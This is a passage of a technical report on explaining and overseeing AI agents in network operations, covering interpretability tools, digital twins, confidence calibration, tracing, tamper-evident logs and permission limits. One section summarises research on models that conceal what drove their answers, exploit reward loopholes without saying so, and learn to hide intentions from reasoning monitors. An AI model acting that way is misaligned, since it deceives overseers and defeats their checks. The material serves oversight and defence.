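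For Pensieve, a neural network that chooses video quality, Meng and colleagues cut the tree from as many as 1,000 end points to 200 and lost less than 0.6% of performance. The tree also helped them correct a fault. On a steady link of 3,000 kilobits per second (kbit/s), the best choice was always the 2,850 kbit/s version of the video, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between the 1,850 and 4,300 kbit/s versions. The tree copied this behaviour. When the researchers added more examples of the neglected options to the tree's training data, it performed about 1% better on average than the original network. Correcting Pensieve itself would have meant changing its reward and retraining it for hours or days.

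A tree with 200 end points is too large to read during a two-hour maintenance window, so it suits engineers who are testing a controller before it goes into service.

### Which routing choices matter

A decision tree doesn't suit a controller that sets the routes for a whole network at once, and for these Metis uses another method. It starts with a table, I, that has a row for each path and a column for each link. An entry is 1 if the path uses the link and 0 if it doesn't. Metis then looks for a second table, W, whose entries lie between 0 and the matching entry of I, and which makes the following sum as small as possible:

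D(Y_W, Y_I) + λ₁‖W‖ + λ₂H(W)

Y_I stands for the controller's original decisions and Y_W for its decisions after Metis has weakened its inputs according to W. D measures how much the two differ. ‖W‖ is the sum of all the entries in W, so it penalises every connection that Metis keeps. H(W) is the entropy of W, which penalises values near 0.5. An entry of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to H, while an entry of 0.95 adds only 0.20. The engineer sets λ₁ and λ₂ to weight the ‖W‖ and H(W) terms.

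An entry stays close to 1 only if weakening that connection would change the routing enough to outweigh the penalty. Meng and colleagues tried this on the routing controller RouteNet*, using a map of NSFNET, an early American research network. On the path from node 6 to node 9, the link from 6 to 7 scored 0.886. The other candidate paths began with a different link and were longer. On another path, the link from 10 to 9 scored 0.878 because the alternative of equal length crossed a congested link.

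Metis found the places where the choice mattered, but the researchers got the reasons, "shorter" and "less congested", by looking at the map. Similarly, at R7, a high score for the link towards R9 would show that the controller's routing depends heavily on that link, but the operator would have to compare R9 with R4 to see why.

The scores help when an operator wants to overrule the controller. If a path has two possible detours, the one that leaves it at the lower-scoring link should be faster, since the original choice mattered less there. Meng and colleagues checked 750 such cases and found that the detour at the lower-scoring link was faster in 72% of them. Another 19% were close to the dividing line. This is much better than guessing, but not good enough for a core router without a further check.

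### A perfect copy with the wrong reasons

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) uses decision trees to look for "shortcuts", patterns that give the right answer on the test data but fail elsewhere. Its tool, Trustee, works on any model that accepts inputs and returns predictions. Trustee builds several candidate trees, keeps the one that agrees most with the others, and shows the user only the few branches that cover the most cases.

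The researchers applied Trustee to a neural network that separated VPN traffic from other traffic with a reported accuracy of nearly 100%. Trustee produced a decision tree with three questions, each about a single byte of the recording, that matched every decision the network made on the test cases. The network had learned to recognise how the traffic was recorded rather than whether it used a VPN. The recordings of ordinary traffic all began with an Ethernet header, and about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked one, so the same byte position held a protocol number in one group and part of a hardware address in the other.

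Jacobs and colleagues then changed those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. The tree would have misclassified every VPN sample, but the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, stayed at 0.955. It fell to 0.856 when they altered bytes 32 to 63, and to 0.398, about as good as random guessing, when they altered the first 128 bytes. The network therefore had many shortcuts available besides the three in the tree.

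A simple model's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original model. Trustee measures it as the F1 score between the two sets of outputs. This experiment shows that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be unfaithful. The tree was still useful because it led the researchers to a real defect, but they learned the extent of the defect only by changing the inputs. They also warn that a tree without visible shortcuts doesn't prove that the model has none.

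### Explanations in an operator's terms

More recent work tries to replace raw measurements with ideas that operators already use. *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with raw measurements using Trustee's tree for Gelato, a newer video controller. The tree had 195 questions, reduced to 61 by pruning. To explain one choice of low video quality, an operator had to follow seven questions about buffer levels and chunk sizes at different moments.

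Agua gives the answer as a short list of weighted concepts, such as "Extreme Network Degradation". An LLM first proposes concepts from a survey of the field, and an operator can edit the list. An LLM also describes sample inputs in words, and software scores how closely each description resembles each concept. Agua then trains a small model to estimate those scores from the controller's internal values. Its last step calculates the controller's output as a weighted sum of the scores:

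output = Wᵀδ(x) + b

In this formula, δ(x) is the list of concept scores for input x, W holds the weights and b is a constant. Since the last step is a sum, an engineer can read off how much each concept contributed. The engineer can also calculate the same sum for an option the controller rejected, which is close to what the R7 operator wants when asking about R4. In the video example, medium quality would have needed more weight on "Moderate Network Throughput" and on avoiding large changes in quality.

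Patel and colleagues measured the fidelity of Agua and Trustee on three controllers. The two had similar scores on video streaming (0.983 for Agua and 0.946 for Trustee) and on detecting denial-of-service attacks (1.000 and 0.991). On congestion control, where a program decides how fast to send data, Agua scored 0.936 and Trustee scored 0.215.

The VPN classifier example is a reason not to accept an explanation on high fidelity alone. *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions* (Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst) reports that Agua's concepts cover only 13.3% of the variation in internal representations for video, 8.7% for congestion control and 12.7% for attack detection. Much of the rest may be noise, because the representations have 3,096 dimensions, so the paper also examines the strongest components separately. The concepts covered nearly all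 of the components that account for about 76% of the variation for congestion control, and between 58% and 64% for the other two tasks.

The second set of figures is weaker evidence than it seems. Almost any eight vectors will span an eight-dimensional space, so eight badly chosen concepts could also cover the eight strongest components. Ruling this out would require repeating the measurement with random vectors and showing that the real concepts do better. Niedermayer and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature with little variation can still decide an outcome. It is still unclear how much of these controllers' reasoning the concepts capture.

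Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid part of the problem by using the explanation itself to make decisions. Their system, DeRAN, learns readable rules from a neural network that controls a mobile network, and the rules then replace the neural network. Experts first define concepts such as "target cell load" and choose which measurements may be used for each one. For decisions with a few options, such as which cell should serve a phone, DeRAN learns if-then rules about these concepts. For continuous quantities, such as each service's share of radio capacity, it learns a formula. A final check corrects actions that would break known limits, or replaces a risky action with an earlier one that proved safe.

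On a live 5G test network, DeRAN's rules achieved 78% of the original controller's reward when sharing out capacity and 87% when moving phones between cells. A company would have to decide whether readable rules are worth that loss. The rules are also a little less transparent than they look, because a learned model still calculates the value of each concept from the raw measurements. And DeRAN keeps refitting the rules to the neural network's latest behaviour, so they may have changed since an engineer last reviewed them.

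*SymbXRL* (2026) explains mobile network controllers symbolically, and engineers can use the explanations to steer a controller towards a chosen intent. In tests, this steering also improved the controller's performance.

All these systems explain controllers that receive a fixed set of measurements. An LLM agent reads documents of any length and remembers earlier steps. Meng and colleagues concede that a decision tree can't faithfully capture a neural network with its own internal memory. A company could still fit a simple model to one narrow, repeated decision. It might give the agent 200 invented maintenance requests on the twin, vary the router loads and the documents, fit a tree to 150 of the agent's choices and test it on the other 50. If the rule "pick the router that the document names" predicted 46 of those 50 choices and the rule "pick the router with the most spare capacity" predicted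 33, the engineers would know which input to change next.

### The digital twin as a source of explanations

Engineers can use a twin to answer the question about R4 without involving the LLM. They route the traffic through R4 in the twin and measure the voice delay. In this example, the delay is 34 ms, which is over the 30 ms limit, compared with 27 ms through R9.

How reliable that answer is depends on how accurate the twin's past predictions have been. If they have been wrong by up to 5 ms, the true figure could be anywhere from 29 to 39 ms for R4 and from 22 to 32 ms for R9, so neither is certain to fall on the predicted side of the limit. The 7 ms gap between the routers may be more reliable than either figure, because an error in the traffic forecast would probably shift both in the same direction. An error in R9's capacity would change the gap, because it would affect only R9's figure.

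The operator also has to pick the right alternative to test, because testing one rejected option can't show that the chosen plan was the best. R4 alone fails, but splitting the traffic between R4 and R9 might give 24 ms and leave more spare capacity on both.

Cui and colleagues propose a different comparison, in which the system predicts what will happen if the operator does nothing, such as packet loss rising by a certain percentage within a certain time. This is useful when the agent proposes to repair a fault, because the operator has to weigh the repair against waiting. For planned work like the R7 upgrade, the operator would only learn that traffic keeps flowing through R7 if nobody moves it.

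A twin can also help explain the agent itself. *Research Challenges in Coupling Artificial Intelligence and Network Management* (François, Clemm and colleagues, 2026), which reflects the consensus of an internet research group, suggests exploring a twin in reverse to explain a model's output. It doesn't describe a procedure, but one follows from the R7 case. Engineers lower R9's spare capacity in the twin step by step and ask the agent for a new plan each time. If the agent switches to R4 once R9 becomes too full, spare capacity probably influenced the choice. If it still picks R9 when R9 has 200 Gbit/s to spare and R4 has 600, then "R9 has the most spare capacity" was not the real reason. The agent's choice may vary between runs, so engineers need to repeat each step several times.

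This is the same method that exposed the VPN classifier, applied to a whole network instead of a few bytes. It takes time and computing power, so engineers would use it before they trust an agent with a type of change, not at 01:55 on the night of the change.

### Testing stated reasoning

An agent's stated reasoning is available at once and in ordinary language, so it is the explanation operators will see most often. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how faithful such reasoning is. The researchers gave LLMs multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed an LLM's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

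The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning, so an operator can't assume that a detailed explanation is faithful.

In another experiment, the researchers trained an LLM on tasks with a loophole that earned a high reward for a wrong answer. It learned to use the loophole in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six types of task, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

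The old maintenance document on R7 resembles one of these hints. In the invented test with 50 runs, the document accounted for about 25 of the choices of R9. If only 10 of the written explanations mention it, then in at least 15 or so runs the agent left out the document that decided its choice. The statement "R9 has the most spare capacity" could be true even in those runs.

Training can make reasoning text less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 13 October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, so anyone reading only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why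 it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Network companies could repeat this mistake on a smaller scale. In the ICON architecture, operators can comment on an agent's "reasoning paths" after a task, and the company can use those comments to revise its prompts and rules. Revising a prompt is much milder than retraining, but if operators complain whenever the reasoning mentions an old document, the agent may stop mentioning old documents while still using them. It is safer to complain that the agent used the document, then check the retrieval log to see whether it has stopped doing so.

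Reasoning text can still help people find faults even when it is incomplete. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had one LLM check another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it had only the actions. Like Google, they found that penalizing the model during training when the monitor flagged its reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions.

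*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. An LLM can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but when a task is too hard to do in one step, it has to write out intermediate results to use them. In the paper's tests, models doing such tasks had difficulty hiding what they were doing and needed considerable help to succeed.

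If that is right, the R7 agent's reasoning should be more reliable on some points than on others. Comparing predicted loads on a dozen links across three routers takes several steps, so an error there will probably show in the text. If an operator reads "assume R9 has 12 working links" and knows that it has 11, the operator has found a real fault. But copying a router's name from a document takes no intermediate steps, so an operator learns very little from finding no mention of the maintenance document.

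For now, an agent's stated reasoning is worth reading for possible explanations of its decisions, which operators can then confirm or refute using the agent's records, repeated runs and the twin. A company should also check that its operators are reading the reasoning itself, since some LLM suppliers release only a summary.

### Confidence scores

Many proposals attach a number to each decision so that operators know when to look more closely. François and colleagues describe the usual arrangement for classification tasks, in which the system uses a prediction directly if its confidence is high and passes it to a human expert if confidence is low. ICON's escalation works in much the same way, and both depend on the number being a reliable guide to whether the decision is correct.

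A score is calibrated if it matches how often the decisions turn out right. Of the plans an agent scores at 90%, about 90% should succeed. Someone has to define success before calibration can be checked. For R7, it might mean that the router is empty by 02:00 and voice delay stays under 30 ms until 04:00.

Suppose a company has the results of 100 earlier plans.

| Stated confidence | Plans | Successful | Success rate | Gap |
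|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average of the gaps, weighted by each gap's share of the plans. Here it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points. Even with this seemingly small error, if the company lets every plan rated above 80% go ahead without review, it will get 12 failures among the 60 instead of the 6 it expects.

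An operator needs scores that are calibrated and that differ between good plans and bad ones. Scores can have a low calibration error without differing in this way. Of the 100 plans, 74 succeeded, so an agent that gave every plan a score of 74% would have had no calibration error, but its scores would have been useless for deciding which plans to review.

Evidence from 2025 gives little reason to trust an LLM's stated confidence. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues asked LLMs thousands of expert-level questions and had them state their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The first models tested got most answers wrong, usually with high confidence, and their calibration errors were above 70 percentage points. The exam exaggerates the problem because it includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed. Newer models have since replaced the ones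 tested. Calibration also depends on the task, so an exam score, good or bad, would not show how well calibrated an agent is on routing changes.

Agreement between repeated runs can also serve as a score. On R7 this would give 90%, since the agent picked R9 in 45 of the 50 runs with the maintenance document. But most of that agreement came from the document, so if the document is out of date, the agent will be consistently wrong.

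Cui and colleagues give each configuration a confidence score, for example from 0 to 100, and lower it when live measurements are missing. They don't specify how to calculate the score or what event it should predict, and the field in their data model would accept any whole number up to 255. They recognise that confidence scores alone are insufficient, and call for research on how to show operators the model's uncertainty, the uncertainty in its data, the validation results and the possible effect on the network. On R7, the operator could be given statements that are easier to check than "92% confident": the link loads are eight minutes old, the capacity table is one version behind, the twin predicts 27 ms and the change affects 400 Gbit/s of traffic.

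A company that still wants to use scores has to calibrate them on its own changes, and it will have few results for the riskiest ones. If 48 of 60 plans succeed, the true success rate probably lies between 68% and 88%, so the company can be fairly sure that a stated 90% is too high. If 8 of 10 core router changes succeed, the range is about 49% to 94%. The agent's 90% might then be correct, or half of its plans might fail, so the company would have no good basis for letting such changes skip review.

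## Recording what an agent does

Checking an agent's explanation requires a record of its work. For the R7 upgrade, that record has to connect the operator's request to the 12 metric changes and the voice delay that followed. The information comes from several systems, including the agent, the LLM supplier's servers, the digital twin and the routers.

### Logs, metrics and traces

A typical log entry for R7 would be "02:00:05, link 2, routing metric raised from 10 to 1,000". Monitoring metrics, such as the share of tool calls that failed in each five-minute period, are unrelated to the routing metrics on R7's links.

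A trace consists of spans. Each span records a single operation, including its name, its start and end times, and whether it succeeded. It also has its own identifier, the identifier of the trace, and the identifier of its parent, the operation that called it. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the job as a tree, even when the spans come from different machines and arrive out of order.

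The span at the root of the tree covers the agent's whole run. Its child spans cover calls to the LLM and tools, document searches and delegation to other agents. When one agent delegates to another, it has to send the trace identifier and its own span identifier with the request. If the second agent's software ignores them, its work appears as a separate trace. The tree then breaks where work passes from one supplier's agent to another's, which is often where people disagree about who caused a fault.

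### A trace of the R7 upgrade

The invented trace below uses OpenTelemetry's operation names, except for span 10.

| Span | Parent | Start | Operation | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 01:51:00 | invoke_agent: network AI agent | Intent: R7 empty from 02:00 to 04:00, voice delay under 30 ms |
| 2 | 1 | 01:51:01 | chat | LLM splits the request into tasks |
| 3 | 1 | 01:52:00 | execute_tool | Reads link loads on R9 and two other routers |
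| 4 | 1 | 01:52:02 | retrieval | Capacity table, version 14; old maintenance document |
| 5 | 1 | 01:52:05 | chat | LLM picks R9 |
| 6 | 1 | 01:52:40 | invoke_agent: generation agent | Returns a draft with 12 metric changes |
| 7 | 6 | 01:52:41 | chat | LLM writes the draft |
| 8 | 1 | 01:53:20 | invoke_agent: validation agent | Passes the draft |
| 9 | 8 | 01:53:21 | execute_tool | Trial on the twin predicts 27 ms |
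| 10 | 1 | 01:55:00 | Approval wait (custom name) | Two people approve, the second at 01:59:30 |
| 11 | 1 | 02:00:00 | invoke_agent: distribution agent | Receives the approved plan |
| 12–23 | 11 | 02:00:00 to 02:00:55 | execute_tool, 12 times | One NETCONF change every five seconds, with the router's reply |
| 24 | 1 | 02:02:00 | execute_tool | Measured voice delay 27 ms; R7 almost empty |

Parent identifiers show which operation called which, but not where information went. The parent of span 12 is span 11, and the parent of span 11 is span 1, so this chain doesn't lead from a metric change to span 5, where the agent chose R9. The company therefore has to give the plan a number and attach that number to every span that creates, tests, approves or applies the plan.

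### The contents of the record

A trace gives a trajectory record its structure, and Wu and colleagues specify much of the content in ICON's requirements. OBS-1 requires a record of the agent's reasoning text, planned actions, executed steps and observations of the network. For a configuration change, it also requires links from the reasoning to the exact lines that changed, and from those lines to the later state of the network. In the R7 trace, spans 5, 7, 12 to 23 and 24 provide these links, as long as they share a plan number.

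OBS-3 requires a record of every tool's complete input and output, and of the agent's logic for selecting that tool. The tool layer can record inputs and outputs without the agent's help. The selection happens inside the LLM, so the best available evidence of the logic may be the list of tools the agent could have used. If that list included a tool for reading live capacity and the agent used a stored table instead, an engineer can see that a better source was available.

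OBS-4 adds human actions to the trace: pauses, emergency stops, rollbacks, answers to escalations and comments on the agent's work. Suppose an operator pauses the agent at 02:00:27, after six changes. If the trace omits the pause, an engineer who reads it a week later will see six changes and then no activity, and may look for a crash that never happened. OBS-4 also covers messages between agents and the path of each delegated task.

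### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry has some support for recording an agent's reasoning, although Wu and colleagues object in the July 2026 version of ICON's problem statement that it lacks native support for reasoning logic and confidence. Its Python code defines a type of message content named "reasoning", for text received from the model. A summary of recent versions by the database company Greptime (2026) also lists reasoning tokens among the additions in version 1.41. Tokens are the pieces of text that an LLM reads and writes, so the number of reasoning tokens gives a rough check on whether the recorded reasoning is complete. If the LLM used 3,000 reasoning tokens and the record contains 200 words of reasoning, most of the text is missing.

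The record includes the LLM's reasoning only if the LLM's supplier releases it and the company turns on content capture. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises software makers not to record prompts and outputs by default, and makes recording the inputs and results of tool calls optional. A company that installs the standard software and keeps the default settings would see that the R7 agent called an LLM at 01:52:05, but not what the LLM wrote.

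The objection about confidence is better supported, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists no confidence field for an agent's run. However, the August 2026 architecture draft by Wu and colleagues presents the same conventions as a way to collect "reasoning processes", which is hard to reconcile with the objection they made in July.

They complain that a trace can't show that a step is high-risk, suspended and waiting for a person's approval. The standard vocabulary does lack this. OpenTelemetry lists operations such as running an agent, calling a tool and retrieving documents, but not waiting for approval. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* similarly criticises the fields for identifying the software that ran but not who authorised it. Planning was also missing in April 2026, when Krishnachaitanyakc (2026) proposed adding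 it in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*.

But "no mechanism" is too strong, because a company can use its own operation name, as span 10 does. Another supplier's monitoring software won't recognise that name, however. OpenTelemetry software also normally sends a span when the operation ends, so an operator looking at the trace at 01:57 would not find span 10. The agent should therefore also write a log event when the wait begins.

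Wu and colleagues overstate what OpenTelemetry records when they concede that it can log every decision. The choice of R9 happens during a call to the LLM and has no span of its own, so an engineer can find it only by reading the output. Even some tool calls may be missing, since developers have to add recording by hand where OpenTelemetry's automatic recording doesn't cover them. A company that wants a record of decisions has to define one, with fields for the chosen option, the rejected options and the plan number.

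These conventions are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them there by 21 August. Version 1.37 had already renamed the field that identifies the LLM's provider. A saved search for the old name would miss newer records without producing an error, so a company should store the version of the conventions with every record.

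### Altered records and missing records

OBS-5 requires records in which any alteration or omission leaves evidence, and suggests cryptographic hashing. A hash function turns data of any length into a short number. With a good one, such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same number. In a hash chain, the hash of each record also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

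Here rᵢ is record number i and hᵢ is its hash. In a toy version of the chain, each record is a two-digit number, the starting hash is 0, and each new hash is the last two digits of 7 × (previous hash) + record. For the records 41, 18 and 63, the hashes are 41, 05 and 98. The company stores the final hash, 98, in a separate system.

| What happened | Records found later | Recalculated hashes | Stored final hash | Result |
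|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41, 18, 63 | 41, 05, 98 | 98 | Match |
| Someone changed 18 to 19 | 41, 19, 63 | 41, 06, 05 | 98 | Mismatch |
| Someone deleted 18 | 41, 63 | 41, 50 | 98 | Mismatch |
| The agent never wrote 18 | 41, 63 | 41, 50 | 50 | Match |

In the last case, hashing can't reveal the omission because the missing record never affected any hash. The separate copy of the final hash also matters because a person who controls the whole log could change a record and recalculate every hash after it. If the company copies the latest hash once an hour, that person can still change any record added since the last copy without being detected.

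A company needs a second source to detect missing records. Router R7 keeps its own log of NETCONF changes, so if that log has 12 entries and the trace has 11, the trace is missing one. Having the tool layer record each action also helps, since the agents have to go through that layer to reach a router. Reasoning text usually has no second source apart from the token count.

### Clocks and the order of events

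The trace and the router's log can be compared only if the agent's and router's clocks agree. Suppose voice delay passes its limit and triggers an alarm at 02:00:41, one second after the ninth metric change. If the agent's clock runs three seconds ahead of the monitoring system's, the trace will show that change at 02:00:43. An engineer would conclude that the change came after the alarm and could not have caused it.

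OBS-8 calls for an authoritative clock and a model of causal order. One such model, which Leslie Lamport published in 1978, uses counters instead of clock times. Each program adds one to its counter at every event and includes the number in its messages. When a program receives a message, it sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own number and the number in the message. A request therefore always has a lower number than its reply, even if a clock is wrong.

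This works well for messages between agents, but it can't connect the ninth change to the alarm. The link between them is ordinary voice traffic that moved from R7 to R9, and voice packets don't include the agent's counter. The routers and monitoring equipment therefore need accurate clocks, as do the agents' servers.

### From an alarm to its cause

Under OBS-7, an engineer must be able to trace an alarm or a change in the network's state back to the reasoning step or tool call that triggered it. If voice delay through R9 jumps to 38 ms at 02:00:41, the search might go like this.

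1. The engineer lists all recent changes to R9 and to routers that can send it traffic. The list has nine entries, which are spans 12 to 20.

2. The plan number on those spans leads to the approval, the twin trial and the step at which the agent chose R9.

3. The trial had predicted 27 ms, so either the twin or its data was wrong. Span 4 shows that the agent read version 14 of the capacity table. Version 15, which reflects R9's lost link, was already available.

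4. The engineer loads version 15 into the twin and runs the night again, once with the nine changes and once without them. If delay passes 30 ms only in the first run, the changes caused the alarm.

Engineers should not skip the last step, because changes and alarms are both common on a large network and some will coincide by chance. If delay exceeds 30 ms in both runs, the engineer should look for another cause, such as a sudden rise in traffic. OBS-7 calls for attribution but sets no standard for telling a cause from a coincidence.

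### Which agent was at fault

Finding the steps that led to a fault does not settle which one to blame. The network AI agent read an old table, the validation agent passed the plan, and two people approved it. Wu and colleagues describe responsibility in such cases as scattered along a chain of agents, models and software layers, which makes it highly ambiguous who should answer for the result.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. On R7 that is span 4, because an agent that had read version 15 would have made a different plan. The rule is useful for deciding what to repair, but it is less fair for assigning responsibility, because it assigns none to the validation agent, whose job was to catch such mistakes.

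The rule is also hard to apply when no single step is wrong. If a second agent takes R9 out of service on the same night, cancelling either plan would prevent the failure, and each agent's trace looks sound. An engineer will find the conflict only by searching all traces for actions that affect the same router at the same time. Each span therefore needs to list the routers and links that its action affects, including those it doesn't change directly.

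Researchers have tested whether LLMs can find which agent and step caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, had people mark the responsible agent and step, and asked LLMs to identify them. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 148 traces in which people had labelled the errors, and the best model scored 11% at locating and classifying them. For *AgenTracer* (2025), another group inserted known faults into agents' runs and replayed failed runs with corrections. They used the results to train a small model for this task, and it outperformed much larger general-purpose models by up to 18%.

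None of these results come from networks, and current models are much stronger than the ones tested, so they probably do better. A company can measure the attribution software's accuracy on its own twin by giving an agent an outdated table in 50 trial runs and counting how often the software points to the step where the agent read it. Until the company has done this, an engineer should treat the software's answer as a suggestion about where to look first.

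### Gradual changes in behaviour

Some problems never cause an alarm. Wu and colleagues use the term "agent drift" for a gradual decline in an agent's performance or in its alignment with its owners' intentions. They distinguish drift in how well the agent achieves its goals, in the information it works from, in its planning, and in its dealings with tools and other agents. They report that no existing method handles every case, and that current methods find drift only after it has happened.

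The measurements in OBS-10 are a starting point. They include failed tool calls, how long each action takes, rollback rates, token use, task completion and the average time to repair a fault. A small shift in any of them is hard to distinguish from chance in a single week, but it becomes easier over several weeks.

Suppose the agents make 500 changes a week and engineers normally roll back 4% of them, or 20. The standard deviation from chance alone is about 4.4, so a week with 27 rollbacks is unremarkable. Suppose the next five weeks have 23, 25, 24, 27 and 26 rollbacks. No single week stands out, but the total is 125 instead of the expected 100. Over five weeks the standard deviation is 9.8, so the excess is about 2.6 standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 such periods. But if the company watches 30 measurements this way, it should expect a few false alarms.

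A real rise may still have a harmless cause, such as a month of unusually difficult upgrades. To rule this out, engineers can give the agent the same 50 invented requests on the twin every week and compare the results. Wu and colleagues mention a related practice, comparing an agent's live tasks with its evaluation tasks. Engineers should also check whether the supplier has replaced the LLM. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model the agent requested and the model that responded, and a difference between them might explain a sudden change that looks like drift on a monthly chart.

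### Storage and overload

If a company has 200 agents that each take 30 actions an hour, they take 200 × 30 × 24 = 144,000 actions a day. In this example, each action produces three spans of 1 kilobyte (kB) each and has a prompt of 20,000 tokens at 4 bytes each (80 kB). The LLM writes 1,000 tokens (4 kB) per action, and tool results add 16 kB.

| What the company keeps | Per action | Per day | Per year |
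|---|---|---|---|
| Span metadata alone | 3 kB | 0.43 gigabytes (GB) | 158 GB |
| Prompts, outputs and tool results | 100 kB | 14.4 GB | 5.3 terabytes |

The full content is about 33 times as large as the metadata, but a year of it would fit on one large hard disk. The estimate depends mostly on prompt length. With prompts of 200,000 tokens, the content would come to 118 GB a day. Much of that would be repetition, because an agent usually resends the whole history of a task with every call to the LLM. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards would remove most of the repetition.

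Bursts are harder to handle than the daily total. On average the agents take 1.7 actions a second, but after a serious fault all 200 might act every second, 120 times the usual rate. Collectors could then lose records just when engineers most need them. OBS-9 calls for slowing the senders, keeping only a sample of the records, and limiting how long the company stores them. It also recommends that the system monitor itself for lost data and delays.

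Sampling conflicts with OBS-1, which requires complete trajectories. If the software keeps one trace in ten, there is a 90% chance that it discards the R7 trace. It may also decide whether to keep a trace at the start of an operation, before anyone knows whether the operation will fail. A sensible compromise is to keep every configuration change, approval and human intervention, and to sample only repeated readings such as link loads. The agent could also wait until the system has stored the record of each change before making the next one. The wait would matter little during planned maintenance, but it could delay an urgent repair.

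### Sensitive information in the records

Full records could help an attacker who obtains them. The R7 trace lists the core routers, their spare capacity and when one of them will be out of service. Prompts and tool results may also contain passwords or customers' details. OpenTelemetry leaves this content out by default and cites its sensitivity as one reason.

OBS-6 addresses the danger by requiring software to redact sensitive data before storing or exporting it, without making the records less useful to authorised operators. These aims can conflict. If the software deletes the name "R9" before storage, even authorised operators cannot trace the voice alarm. One solution is to replace each name with a consistent code, so that R9 is "node 417" in every record, and give the key to only a few people. The software has to do this before it calculates the hashes, because later redaction would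 break the chain.

Passwords are easier to keep out of the record because the tool layer can add them after the agent has made its request, so they never enter the agent's text. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing content separately, with its own access rules, and putting only a reference in the span. It has not yet documented a common way to write those references.

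These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Reasoning text can mention anything the agent has read, and software that looks for passwords or names will miss some. Coded names give limited protection, because someone who knows the network could recognise a router with 12 links and 400 Gbit/s of traffic. But if the company kept no content, it couldn't find out why R9 became overloaded, so it couldn't prevent it from happening again. The better choice for core routers is to keep the content, restrict access to it and delete it after a fixed period.

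### Records that nobody reads

The other common objection is that records protect people only if someone reads them, and no team of operators could read 144,000 actions a day. Data & Society say that oversight needs people to shape the task beforehand, monitor the work and audit it afterwards, but warn that each practice has limits. For example, auditing the R7 trace on Monday would not have helped anyone whose call broke up at 02:00 on Sunday.

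Software can read the records instead, and many useful checks don't need an LLM. A short program can compare the number of changes in the trace with the number in R7's log. Another can compare the version of each document the agent read with the latest version. If this second program runs while the agent is waiting for approval, it will find the outdated capacity table before the agent changes any metrics.

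Checks like these find only problems that someone anticipated, so people still need to read some traces. A small random sample can reveal a fairly common fault. If 2% of changes have a problem that the automatic checks miss, an engineer who examines 50 changes at random has a 64% chance of seeing at least one with the problem. For a fault that affects one change in 1,000, the chance is only about 5%, and the company will probably learn of it from an alarm and have to trace the alarm back to the change.

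## Setting limits and permissions before an agent acts

A good record lets an engineer trace dropped calls to an outdated capacity table afterwards, but limits set in advance can prevent the calls from dropping. The ICON requirements by Wu and colleagues include 17 on control (CTL-1 to CTL-17), most of which concern such limits.

How well a limit holds depends on which software enforces it. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never change more than 10 links", only makes a violation less likely, because nothing stops an agent that ignores or misreads it. Checks inside the agent's own program are stronger, but an agent that can write code may be able to get around them. The most important limits therefore belong in the tool layer, the controller or the router, where the agent can't change them.

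### Guardrails and quality gates

A guardrail checks messages such as requests to the LLM, its answers and calls to tools. It might be a fixed rule or a second LLM that looks for unsafe content. In their problem statement, Wu and colleagues object that most guardrails examine text, although the harm occurs when a tool call reaches a live system. A filter on the operator's request will also miss an instruction hidden in a document the agent retrieves.

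A quality gate between two stages of work tests whether the result of the first is good enough for the second. For R7, a gate after the trial on the digital twin could require a predicted voice delay of 25 ms or less, to allow for the twin's errors of up to 5 ms. The predicted delay for the R7 plan is 27 ms, so the plan would go back to the agent before an operator spent any time on it.

In July 2026, Wu and colleagues found no agent framework with a feature called a quality gate. Developers build gates from the parts their framework offers, so a supervisor outside the framework has no standard way to see what a gate tested or why a plan passed.

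### Ten checks on the R7 plan

ICON does not set an order for its checks. The table shows one reasonable order, with invented limits.

| Check | Requirement | Result for R7 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | CTL-13 | Passes if the plan also restores the old metrics by 04:00 |
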